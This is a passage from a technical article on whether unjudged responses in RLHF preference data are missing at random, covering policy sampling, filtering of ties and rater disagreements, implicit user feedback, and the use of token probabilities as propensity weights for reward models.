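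| The analyst's model uses | Responses compared | Chance of a draw if the rater would approve | Chance of a draw if the rater would reject | Missing judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | All 100 | 0.0138 | 0.0053 | MNAR |
| Tone and correctness | The 50 correct ones | 0.016 | 0.016 | MAR |
| Tone and correctness | The 50 incorrect ones | 0.004 | 0.004 | MAR |

Both analysts have the same records from the same policy. This situation is why Marlin and colleagues caution that MAR can hold for the true underlying model of the data but not for more simplistic models.

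*Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness* (Lu and Copas, 2004) discusses the first analyst's position as a special case. With a single variable and nothing else to condition on, MAR and MCAR are the same condition, because under MAR the chance that a value is missing cannot depend on the value itself, and there is no other recorded value for it to depend on. For an analyst who sees only tone, any correlation between approval and selection therefore makes the data MNAR.

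MNAR data can still lead to correct estimates. Lu and Copas construct a case with two related measurements, where the second may be missing because of its own value. The missingness is still ignorable, because once the first measurement is known, the second adds no information about the parameter of interest. They prove that such a case cannot arise if the family of models is "complete", which roughly means that only a function equal to zero everywhere can average to zero under every model in the family. A simple approval rate belongs to a complete family, so this exception does not apply to the first analyst.

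The first analyst can still get the right average by using the policy's probabilities. If the developer had picked responses uniformly, each would have had a probability of 0.01. Each judgment of a correct response should therefore count 0.01/0.016 = 0.625 times, and each judgment of an incorrect one 0.01/0.004 = 2.5 times. The weighted average is

0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55.

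The analyst can compute these weights from the probability the policy gave each response, without knowing which responses are correct. Sävje proves that such weighting is unbiased for any known selection probabilities above zero, even if they correlate perfectly with the outcomes. He calls the known probability a sort of universal control variable. It describes how the selection worked, unlike ordinary recorded variables, which describe the things selected.

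Sävje also shows that selection related to the outcome can make an estimate more precise. Here the gain is small. With n judgments, the variance of the weighted average is about 0.229/n, compared with 0.2475/n for a uniform draw.

### Which facts an analyst needs

An analyst needs to condition only on features of the text that affect both the chance of a draw and the judgment. If a policy favours responses that mention the weather, but raters do not care about the weather, a reward model can omit that feature. It can also omit spelling mistakes that annoy raters but are equally common in probable and improbable responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the first simplification when they assume that only a limited set of features affects the reward. Their approach still requires every relevant combination of features to occur in the data.

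The two papers that assume MAR for human judgments of AI output condition on different facts. *Labels or Preferences?* conditions on the input and both AI outputs. Frauen and colleagues, in their work on ranking language models, condition on the prompt alone, because they want to know how often one model beats another on a given prompt, averaged over the models' responses. Their assumption would be false if a leaderboard operator skipped comparisons in which one model had refused to answer. Refusals usually lose, so the skipped comparisons would tend to have different outcomes from the judged ones. The same rule would satisfy MAR if the analysis also conditioned on both responses.

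Survey statisticians face a similar choice. Parker, Janicki and Holan (2019), in *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation*, review what analysts can do when a survey's sampling is "informative", meaning that people's chances of selection are related to their answers. One solution is to include in the model every variable that the designers used to choose the sample. Parker and colleagues regard the difficulty as mainly practical, because analysts seldom know all those variables or how they relate to the answers, and a model that includes enough of them can become too complicated to fit. Developers of language models, unlike these analysts, have every variable that matters for the draw, because the text contains them all. But they do not know how the text relates to the judgment, which is what a reward model is supposed to learn.

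### Whether the choice of definition matters

Whether data count as MAR could also depend on which definition an analyst adopts. Seaman and colleagues illustrate the difference between the realised and everywhere definitions with a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a dataset in which every value happened to be present although high or low values could have gone missing. Each was right under his own definition. Heitjan used the realised definition and called the data MAR, since there were no missing values for the pattern to depend on. Diggle used the everywhere definition and said the data were not MAR, since the process could have hidden values for being high or low.

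Preference data from a single fixed policy satisfy both versions. The probability of any pattern of judged and unjudged pairs is a product of the policy's probabilities, so it does not depend on any judgment. Some statisticians call this stronger condition "covariate-dependent MCAR", because missingness may depend on fully recorded background variables (here, the texts) but not on any outcome.

When judgments are collected in rounds, the data are no longer MCAR but are still MAR. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives a simple medical example with the same structure. A doctor gives every patient one test and gives a second test only to those whose first result is positive. Whether the second result is missing depends on the first, so the data are not MCAR. But a patient who tested negative would have missed the second test whatever its result would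 have been, so the data are MAR. Likewise, the pairs the policy draws in the second round depend on first-round judgments, but only on those the developer has recorded. This is true of every pattern that could have occurred, so the everywhere version of MAR also holds.

Mohan and Pearl define MAR over variables instead of particular patterns. They require missingness to be independent of every variable that is missing in at least some records, given the variables that are always present. A single round of collection satisfies this too, because the prompts and texts are always present. Two rounds may not, because the judgment of a pair drawn in the first round can affect which judgments are missing in the second. That first-round judgment counts as a variable that is sometimes missing, because the policy might not have drawn the pair in another run of the same program.

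Such data are MNAR by Mohan and Pearl's definition, but MAR by both versions that Seaman and colleagues set out. Mohan and Pearl acknowledge that the two approaches can give different answers, but they think researchers rarely know enough about a process in practice to assert Rubin's condition without theirs. A developer who wrote the collection program does know enough to assert Rubin's condition alone.

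The choice of definition therefore affects how data collected in rounds are classified, but not how to fit the reward model. Analysts can calculate standard errors from how sharply the likelihood peaks for the data in hand, or from the average sharpness over all the datasets that might have arisen. Seaman and colleagues recommend the first method because, when data are MAR but not MCAR, the average can be wrong if its calculation ignores how values go missing.

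### A policy that almost never writes a bad response

The derivation is harder to accept when selection is extreme. Suppose developers train the policy in the example until 99.9% of its draws are correct. Each correct response now has a probability of 0.01998 and each incorrect one 0.00002, a ratio of 999 to 1. Average approval is about 0.90 among judged responses but still 0.55 across all 100. It seems odd to call the missing judgments MAR when nearly everything that people would dislike is missing.

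The derivation still applies. The policy draws a given incorrect response with probability 0.00002, whether or not the next rater would approve of it. Raters approve of the few incorrect responses it draws 20% of the time, the same rate as for those it never draws. Given enough judgments, a reward model that uses correctness would still be right about both kinds.

The example becomes starker if opinions don't vary at random, so that everyone approves of every correct response and rejects every incorrect one. Selection and judgment are then almost perfectly aligned, but they are still independent given the text, because the text fixes the judgment and a constant is independent of everything. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same reasoning for treatments that depend on a strict cutoff, such as a programme that admits everyone whose score is above a certain value. Given the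 score, the treatment is constant and therefore independent of the outcomes. The textbook adds that the usual methods still fail, because no treated person can be compared with an untreated person who has the same score.

This kind of independence matters in practice, even though it holds partly because there is nothing left to vary. If the records contain a few judgments of bad responses, those judgments are accurate, and the developer can learn from them. By contrast, in the income survey without an age column, collecting more questionnaires in the same way would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong.

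The main problem with extreme selection is that it leaves little evidence about incorrect responses. A thousand draws contain one incorrect response on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. Weighting does not solve this, because each incorrect response would have a weight of 500, and a single approval of one would add 0.5 to an average based on a thousand judgments. About 82% of samples would contain no such approval and give an estimate near 0.45, while about 16% would contain exactly one and give an estimate near 0.95. The estimates would average 0.55 over many repetitions, as expected in theory, but hardly any single estimate would be close to that value. If the policy could not draw incorrect responses at all, the average of the estimates would also be wrong.

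### Reward models that leave something out

A critic could accept the derivation but object that it describes no actual reward model. The data are MAR given everything relevant in the text, but no reward model uses all of it. In practice, every developer is in the position of the analyst who sees only tone, or somewhere between the two analysts, so the missing judgments are MNAR for them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) supports the premise. It traces reward models' reliance on superficial features of responses to artefacts in widely used training data. The paper isolates such features experimentally and compares the models' preferences with people's. Further training on examples designed to correct the problem reduced the average mismatch by 6.9%, but much of it remained. In such cases the network receives the whole text but learns to give some features the wrong weight.

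This evidence shows that reward models misuse features, which supports a narrower conclusion than the critic's. A misused feature makes the missing judgments MNAR for a reward model only if it influences both people's judgments and which responses the policy samples. Correctness and helpfulness probably influence both, because developers train policies to produce correct and helpful responses, so the critic's concern is reasonable. The size of the problem will vary with the reward model and the policy.

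Calling the data MNAR would also place the fault in the data rather than the model. If the income survey's file has no age column, no reanalysis can recover the missing incomes. But the analyst who sees only tone can address the problem with the existing records, either by fitting a better model to the same texts or by weighting the judgments by the policy's probabilities. Marlin and colleagues could do neither with their self-chosen song ratings and needed new ratings of random songs. The problem the critic raises for preference data is better described as a misspecified model fitted to MAR data. Such a model can still give badly wrong scores to responses that the policy seldom draws.

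## Where the judgment itself decides what is recorded

A policy's draw determines which pairs of responses a person could judge. The reward model can then train on a judgment only if someone makes it and the developer keeps it. The derivation of MAR covers only the draw, so a judgment can still go missing because of its own value after the pair reaches a rater.

### Being shown and being rated

Let S equal 1 if a rater sees a pair, and let R equal 1 if that rater's judgment ends up in the training data. The indicator O is then the product S × R, so

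P(O = 1 | x, y, y′, L) = P(S = 1 | x, y, y′) × P(R = 1 | S = 1, x, y, y′, L).

The policy controls the first factor, which describes the showing stage and does not contain L. The missing judgments are therefore MAR if the rating stage does not depend on L either.

In recommender systems, a person's opinion of an item usually determines whether they rate it, as the LaunchCast listeners' accounts suggest. This self-selection happens at the rating stage, after the person has seen the item.

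A paid rater does not make that decision. The rater must answer each pair they receive and earns the same whatever the answer is. If every pair gets an answer and the developer keeps every answer, the second factor equals 1 and there is no self-selection.

Few projects keep every answer, though. Evidence about what they discard is thin because no open model, as Lambert notes, has come with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. The best accounts come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and Meta's reports on its Llama models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that they and their vendor excluded about half of the annotations they collected.

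### Ties and skipped comparisons

Meta's raters chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers trained only on pairs in the top two categories. The discarded judgments are MNAR because they were dropped for the strength of preference they recorded.

Such a rule discards more data as the policy improves. *Llama 2* (2023) describes over a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. The share that raters marked as negligibly better or unsure rose sharply because later models often gave them two equally good answers.

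The harm from deleting ties depends on how they arise. Davidson's model is one of two standard extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties. In it, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, the odds of winning against losing still equal the ratio of the two strengths, so the Bradley–Terry formula remains exact among the decisive judgments. Deleting ties then wastes data but leaves the estimated reward differences correct, even though the deleted judgments are MNAR.

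In the version by Rao and Kupper, a rater names a winner only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the decisive judgments then no longer follow a logistic function of the reward difference. With a threshold parameter κ of at least 1, the probability of a win is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + κe^(r₂)).

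Suppose κ is 2 and the first response is better by one unit of reward. It wins 57.6% of comparisons, loses 15.5% and ties 26.9%. If the developer deletes the ties, the first response wins 78.8% of the remaining comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit estimates the difference as 1.31 units instead of 1.

Removing the tie button has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters who see no difference but have to choose will pick at random. Under that assumption, the better response wins 71.0% of the time, and the fitted difference shrinks to 0.90. They also found that fine-tuning with a tie model beat plain Bradley–Terry on data that included ties. Language models had supplied those labels, however, because datasets of human judgments with ties are scarce. A developer can find out which tie model suits a group of raters only if the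 interface offers a tie and the dataset records it.

Whether a skipped comparison is MAR or MNAR depends on why the rater skipped it. HelpSteer2's guidelines told raters to skip any sample that contained personal information, such as a name or phone number. Those skips depend only on the text, so the missing judgments are MAR. When a rater skips a pair because neither answer seems better, the missing judgment would have been a tie, so it is MNAR.

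Raters may also reject both responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offered raters six strengths of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". Three to five people judged each pair, and if even one chose the seventh option, the pair was removed from the dataset. If each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of choosing it, only 34% of such pairs remain. The reward model therefore gets little data on which of two bad answers is less bad, and that data comes disproportionately from lenient raters.

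### Disagreements

Disagreement between raters is common, though developers often treat it as a sign of poor data. In MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters favoured different responses in about 39% of pairs, after excluding those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

The simplest rule keeps a pair only if all its raters agree. Suppose 70% of people prefer y to y′, and three people judge the pair independently. All three choose y with probability 0.343 and y′ with probability 0.027, so the rule keeps the pair 37% of the time, and y is the winner in 93% of the kept records. In general, requiring three raters to agree cubes the odds, so a Bradley–Terry fit to the kept records triples every reward difference.

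The responses are still ranked correctly, but the scale of the rewards matters in policy training. The standard objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and τ is the weight on that penalty. Tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing τ by three, so the policy would move further from the reference model than the developer intended.

The HelpSteer rules are milder but harder to analyse. In HelpSteer3-Preference, judgments run from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring the second response. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and averaged them, but dropped the pair of responses if those three differed by more than 2. Suppose five people answer 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The average of all five is zero, but the rule keeps only the first three, so the second response is recorded as better. The −2 and −3 are missing because they disagreed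 with the other three, so they are MNAR.

In HelpSteer2, three people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and two more people rated it if the first three differed by more than 2. This rule is harmless because whether the extra ratings exist depends on ratings already collected, which is compatible with MAR, as when a doctor orders a second test because of the first. The filtering that followed is harmful because it depends on the values of the ratings it discards. The researchers kept only the three ratings in closest agreement, then removed about 10% of samples because of remaining disagreement.

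These deletions may still improve the data. Some dissent comes from careless raters, whose random answers pull estimated differences towards zero. HelpSteer2 acknowledges that disagreement can also reflect real subjectivity, and chose its cutoff as a compromise. The agreement statistic for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.706 to 0.791 in post-processing. Deleting either kind of dissent raises agreement, so the increase doesn't show which kind was removed.

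### Filters by programs and by people

A developer may use a program to remove some responses before raters see them, for example a classifier that detects toxic language. The classifier's score depends only on the text, so the missing judgments are MAR, as they are when an older reward model picks which responses raters see. Recording the scores and the cutoff is still worthwhile, partly because a filter changes the probability that a response reaches a rater.

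Judgments deleted automatically can still be MNAR. For example, a program might delete every judgment that conflicts with an older reward model's prediction. Even if this rule is fully documented, the deleted judgments are MNAR because the rule depends on the judgment as well as the text.

The same distinction applies to human reviewers. HelpSteer2's vendor put each annotation through at least two human reviews and removed annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies describe their training data, quotes the Llama 2 developers as saying they had a process to ensure they used only "high-quality annotations". Lambert expects developers to throw out a larger share of the early batches from a vendor because of quality problems. The missing data would be MAR if developers threw out the whole first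 week by date, but not if they threw out the judgments that looked wrong to somebody.

Suppose that reviewers have the same range of tastes as raters and delete any judgment they disagree with. If 70% of people prefer y, the surviving judgments favour y with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The deletions square the odds, so the reward model would double every difference in reward.

Missing judgments are harder to classify when they depend on opinions that reviewers form before the rating. HelpSteer3-Preference removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses partly by hand. If reviewers apply a written rule mechanically to the text, the missing judgments are close to MAR. They are MNAR if reviewers and raters share information that the text lacks. For example, a reviewer who has heard bad news about a car's brakes might drop an answer that recommends the car, and raters who had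 heard the same news would also have marked it down. If the developer stores the reviewer's opinion of every pair, kept or dropped, an analyst can condition on it. Without that record, an analyst cannot tell from the file that the opinion mattered.

### Copied answers and clicks

Users of a deployed chatbot are free to react or not, so the rating stage is wide open. Wang and colleagues, whose *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* fits reward models to such reactions, describe the record as a product:

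Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion, and Y is 1 if the user copies the response. The values of Y* and T define four groups, but the log contains only Y.

| Group | Likes the response (Y*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copies it (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
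| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A copied response is one the user liked. If a user doesn't copy a response, they may have disliked it, or liked it but not been inclined to copy it. The log therefore captures some approval but no disapproval, so the unrecorded opinions are missing not at random (MNAR), even if users' inclination to copy is unrelated to their opinions. That inclination also varies by subject. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of casual conversation, even if they enjoyed it.

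The proposed method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates the probability that a user likes a response, and the other the probability that the user is disposed to act. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability that the user leaves the response uncopied is 0.7, which includes a 0.3 probability that the user liked it but did nothing. Training therefore treats the uncopied response as 43% liked (0.3/0.7) and 57% disliked, and the two networks update in turn.

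Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with explicit ratings, so that they could hide opinions and still know the true ones. They split the ratings at the median into likes and dislikes. They set the chance of acting at 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one, and also varied the share of likes that showed up as copies. They left the test data unaltered. A naive reward model, which counts every uncopied response as disliked, explained 12% of the variation in the true labels on HelpSteer, 15% on UltraFeedback and 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, and the best of the other methods explained 28%, 48% and 75%. On the HarmBench safety test, a policy trained against ImplicitRM's scores gave 93% safe answers, compared with 84% for the naive model.

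The large gains over the naive model come from an artificial pattern of behaviour. The theory assumes that acting is independent of liking given the text, but in the simulation the chance of acting depends on liking and not on the text. The experiments therefore do not directly test the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that motivates the method.

The log determines only the product of two chances, the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that a user who likes it acts on it. If users copy a certain kind of answer 20% of the time, 40% may like it and half of those copy it, or 80% may like it and a quarter of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated group probabilities are correct, but no one can check this from the log alone.

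*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* studies the same problem in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its simulations, where unhappy users respond more often, the plain average of the ratings is off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model given rough outside information about response rates comes within 4 to 13 points. Without that information, similar models are off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same rating counts.

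Information collected after a missing answer can also help. Wei, Qu and Miao, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, consider patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because they feel worse, but whose later laboratory results are still recorded. An analyst can use those results to recover the average answer if they are related to the missing answer but, with that answer and the patient's recorded condition and treatment held fixed, unrelated to whether the patient gave it. A user's next message might serve the same purpose for an unrated response, although it would be hard to establish that it meets these conditions.

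Users also write their own prompts, so the people who judge one kind of answer may differ from those who judge another, as with Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical experts. Paid raters can cause the same confounding. Meta's raters, for example, held whole conversations with the models and compared two responses at each turn.

### Judgments that shape the next round

Developers usually collect preference data more than once. Llama 3 went through six rounds, and in each one people compared responses from the latest models, which had been trained on earlier judgments. Within a conversation, too, one judgment influences which text raters see next. Lambert explains that when raters judge every turn, the conversation usually continues from the response they chose.

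In *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) found signs of such feedback in film ratings. The MovieLens website asks new users to rate 15 films before personalising recommendations. Average ratings were relatively low for the first 15 films, jumped at the sixteenth, and then gradually declined. Pan and colleagues estimate the chance of each later rating from the user's earlier ones and use it to weight the ratings. They call the general problem MNAR, but the missingness caused by the recommendations is MAR for anyone who has the rating history. They leave out users' own choice of what to rate, since estimating it would require ratings of randomly chosen films.

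An example shows why the history matters. Suppose again that half of a chatbot's users approve of bulleted answers 90% of the time and the other half 20%, so average approval is 55%. Everyone sees one bulleted answer. The chatbot then shows a second one to 80% of those who approved and 20% of those who did not. Users who like bullets are more likely to see the second answer, so approval in that round is about 69%.

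An analyst who has the first-round judgments can correct this. Second-round approval is 77% among users who approved the first time and 28% among those who did not. Weighting these rates by each group's share of users, 55% and 45%, gives 55% again. If the developer has deleted the first round, the same second-round data are MNAR, and the analyst cannot recover the right figure from them.

Deleting judgments is less likely to bias a reward model when one policy serves everybody. The second round's texts still depend on deleted judgments, so the data no longer meet Rubin's condition. But if the deleted judgments don't help predict later ones once the texts are known, a reward model that conditions on the texts can still learn from the second round without bias. At each round, Llama 3's developers trained their reward model on all the available preference data except weak preferences, which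 they filtered out. For direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, they used mainly the latest batches. Most of the history that had shaped the policy was therefore in the reward model's training data but missing from the policy's.

### What a policy reveals about people's preferences

Besides MAR, ignorability requires the policy's weights to be distinct from the reward parameters, meaning that neither set restricts the other. If the policy trained only on judgments in the file, its weights add no information about the reward parameters beyond those judgments. But if it also trained on the same people's judgments in an older dataset that the analyst lacks, its weights carry additional information about their preferences, and the parameters are not distinct.

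In an ideal case, that information would be complete. Suppose the policy has reached the exact optimum of the standard objective for people's true rewards. Its probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ), which gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = τ × [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))].

If τ is 0.1 and training has multiplied the probability of y relative to y′ by 20, the reward difference is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30. An analyst could calculate this without collecting any judgments. Using only judgments of this pair, the analyst would need about 400 to estimate the same difference with a standard error of 0.1.

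A Bradley–Terry fit uses only the judgments and ignores this information. If the data are MAR, its estimate still approaches the true difference as judgments accumulate, so violating the distinct-parameters condition makes the estimate less efficient but does not invalidate it.

Ignoring a policy's probabilities as evidence of what people prefer can discard information, but it is often worthwhile. Real policies are trained against an earlier reward model, and their training stops well short of the optimum. If that reward model overvalued long answers, the policy's probabilities would overstate how much people like them. Using those probabilities as evidence would carry the error into the new reward model, which an analyst could avoid by relying on the new judgments.

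## Token probabilities as propensities

A response's propensity is its chance of reaching a rater. A developer who samples from a language model can calculate propensities because the policy's probabilities describe how the sampler picks responses, even if they are poor evidence of what people prefer. Analysts of recommender systems usually have to estimate propensities.

### From tokens to pairs

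The probability of a response, π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end-of-sequence token, all of which the model computes as it generates the response. The chance that the response appears at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − π(y|x))^n. The probability of drawing two particular responses independently, in a given order, is the product of their probabilities. If two responses have probabilities 0.016 and 0.004, a developer who collects 1,000 pairs for the prompt has a 12% chance of including that pair in either order.

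Propensities become useful when the developer wants to know about a distribution other than the one that generated the data. The developer can then weight the judgments, as in the example with 100 possible responses. Each importance weight is the response's probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the generating policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the weight for a comparison:

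w(x, y, y′) = [π_new(y|x) × π_new(y′|x)] / [π_old(y|x) × π_old(y′|x)].

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that the rater prefers y to y′. Both cancel. The preference probability cancels because people judge a given pair of texts the same way regardless of which policy generated them, so the developer can calculate the weight without a model of the rater.

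### Why recommender systems have to estimate

When users choose what to rate, no program contains the probability of their choice. Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The simpler one assumes that the chance of recording a rating depends only on its value, r, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(O = 1 | Y = r) = P(Y = r | O = 1) × P(O = 1) / P(Y = r).

Analysts can read the two terms in the numerator from the database. The denominator is the share of all ratings, recorded or not, that have the value r. Suppose users have recorded 2% of the ratings in a matrix, and 30% of the recorded ratings are fives. If fives make up 10% of all ratings, the propensity of a five is 6%, but if they make up 3%, the propensity is 20%. To find out which share is right, analysts need ratings of randomly chosen items.

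The other method predicts whether a rating exists from recorded features, such as a user's age and an item's type. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that those features explain the selection, which is doubtful when people choose what to rate by taste.

Saito and Nomura call this difficulty the "propensity contradiction" in *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning*. Weighting is meant to let developers learn without random ratings, but they need random ratings to estimate good weights. On the LaunchCast benchmark, an unweighted model had a mean squared error of 1.73. Weighting with propensities estimated from the self-selected ratings also gave an error of 1.73, which was the best result from four estimators. Estimating propensities with the help of a small random sample reduced the error to 1.13.

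A developer who samples responses from their own policy avoids this circularity because they can learn how the policy selects text without a random sample of judgments.

### The distribution that produced the text

The calculation gives the right propensity only if it uses the distribution the sampler drew from, which often differs from the network's original output. Suppose the network gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9 instead removes the third token and rescales the other two to 0.78 and 0.22. A developer who used 0.7 for the first token under nucleus sampling would underestimate its probability by a factor of 1.11, and over 200 such tokens the error would grow to a factor of 1.4 billion.

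Ackermann and colleagues note that their weight is defined only if the old policy can produce every response the new one can. They add that language models satisfy this condition because softmax, the network's final step, gives every token a positive probability. Truncation breaks the condition by setting some of these probabilities to zero, and no finite weight can make up for missing judgments of responses that the old policy could never produce.

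Developers who generate responses at several temperatures need to average a response's probabilities at those temperatures to get its propensity. If the program picks one of three temperatures at random for each response, the propensity is the mean of the three probabilities.

The same rule applies to data pooled from several models, but it is much harder to follow because the developer needs each model's share of the pool and the probability that each model gives to every response, including responses that other models wrote. Many pooled datasets contain only the texts. A closed model's owner may not disclose probabilities, an old checkpoint may no longer exist, and a response written by a person has no token probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs the generating policy's probability for every response in the training data. An analyst without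 those probabilities has to estimate them, much as analysts of film ratings do.

Filtering responses after generation also changes their propensities. If a program rejects half of a policy's draws and the developer replaces them with new draws that pass, every response that can pass becomes twice as likely to reach a rater.

Even with one known model and no filter, recomputing a probability may not reproduce the original number. Developers commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two on identical weights of Qwen3-8B. The two programs gave the same tokens different probabilities, and at some positions the most probable token also differed. These differences come from rounding, because computers add numbers with limited precision and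 the order of addition affects the result. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) explains that the two kinds of program add in different orders, round at different points and often store intermediate results at different precision.

These discrepancies are usually tiny, but a few are enormous. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured them as a difference ε in log-odds. If the training program gives a token probability p, the ratio between its probability and the generating program's is

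p + (1 − p) × e^ε.

When ε is 2, the ratio is 4.2 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.06 for one with p = 0.99, so the effect is largest for uncertain tokens. In a dense model the differences stayed close to zero. They were much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, because a rounding error can switch a token to a different subnetwork. In one such model e^ε averaged about 7 but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a handful of tokens with very large values dominated the second average. Most of this excess disappears once the formula accounts for how confident the model was. The rest still made the theoretical error bound for exact correction more than twenty times the bound on random error without any correction.

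The true propensity is the probability the generating program used when it sampled the token, so Yu and colleagues require the log-probability recorded at that step. Recording it takes little effort if the developer plans ahead. Anyone who later wants the ratio of a new policy's probability to the recorded one should also calculate the new probability with the program that will generate the new policy's text. Otherwise, the numerator will contain rounding error.

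### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

Many language models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and raters may see only the answer. Let z be the hidden text. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every passage the model might have written first:

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) × π(y|x, z).

A single sample contains only one line of reasoning, z. Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 80% of the time and then gives a certain answer with probability 0.001. The other 20% of the time, it follows a different line and gives the same answer with probability 0.5. The answer's true propensity is about 0.10, but a developer who read the token probabilities from one record would get 0.001 or 0.5.

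With real models the sum has too many terms to calculate. The developer can estimate it by generating new reasoning passages and averaging the recorded answer's probability after each one. This estimate is unbiased, but most new passages would lead to different wording, so a long answer's estimate depends on the rare passages that lead to wording close to the recorded answer's.

If the developer has kept z, they can avoid the sum by treating the reasoning and the answer as one long response and using the ratio π_new(z, y|x) / π_old(z, y|x). This weight also gives the right average. But it varies at least as much as the weight for the answer alone, and usually more, because it includes differences in the reasoning, which the rater never saw and which may run to thousands of tokens for a 200-token answer.

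The missing judgments are still MAR, not MNAR, because the hidden text depends on the prompt and random numbers, as the answer does, and the sum over z contains no judgment. The propensity exists, but the developer cannot calculate it exactly.

### One meaning, many wordings

Raters mostly react to what a response says and how it comes across, but the computed probability is for one exact string. A model might refuse a request 30% of the time while giving every individual refusal a probability below 10^(−30), because a refusal can be worded in so many ways. Someone who saw only the string's probability would conclude that refusals were very rare in the data.

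Differences in wording can also produce extreme weights where no correction is necessary. Suppose an old policy writes "cannot" 90% of the time and "can't" 10% of the time, a new policy reverses these probabilities, and raters do not care which one they read. Each "can't" multiplies a response's weight by 9, and each "cannot" divides it by 9. After ten such choices, the weights range from about 1/(3.5 billion) to 3.5 billion. The two policies' answers are equally good, so an unweighted average would have been correct, and the weights add only noise.

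*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) attaches propensities to strategies instead. The paper covers systems that write messages, such as supportive replies to people in distress, and that learn from records of how well an older system's messages worked. Its method, PolicyLift, trains an encoder to sort messages into a small number of groups that predict the outcome and that the old system used across many contexts. A second stage chooses the best group for each context. To produce a message, the method samples from the old system until it gets one from the chosen group, which takes ten attempts on average if the group has probability 0.1.

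A developer can estimate a group's propensity without access to token probabilities, by sampling from the policy and counting. If 300 of 1,000 fresh responses are refusals, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Nobody has to judge the quality of these responses. The propensity closest to what raters care about therefore has to be estimated, but this is much easier than in recommender systems because the developer can draw as many samples as they like.

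Grouping can introduce its own error. If one group contains both polite and curt refusals, and the new policy is curt more often, then judgments of the old policy's refusals will overstate the quality of the new ones. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that this error vanishes if outcomes do not vary within a group, or if the new policy keeps the old one's mix of messages within each group. PolicyLift meets the second condition by drawing its messages from the old system, as long as it keeps sampling until it finds a match. A policy that has been trained further is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

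### Two hundred tokens

Even a perfectly recorded propensity may be of little use, because long responses make the weights extreme. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a probability of about 10^(−31). When a developer compares two similar policies, the ratio of their probabilities is much less extreme, but small differences per token still compound. The table shows the weight when a new policy makes every token in a response 1% or 5% more probable than the old policy did.

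| Tokens per response | One response, 1% higher | Pair, 1% higher | One response, 5% higher | Pair, 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 54 | 17,000 | 300 million |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 440 million | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^42 |

The pair columns assume that both responses have the same length and the same increase in probability. The new policy cannot make every response more likely, so some become less likely. A 200-token response whose tokens each lose 5% of their probability has a weight of 0.00004.

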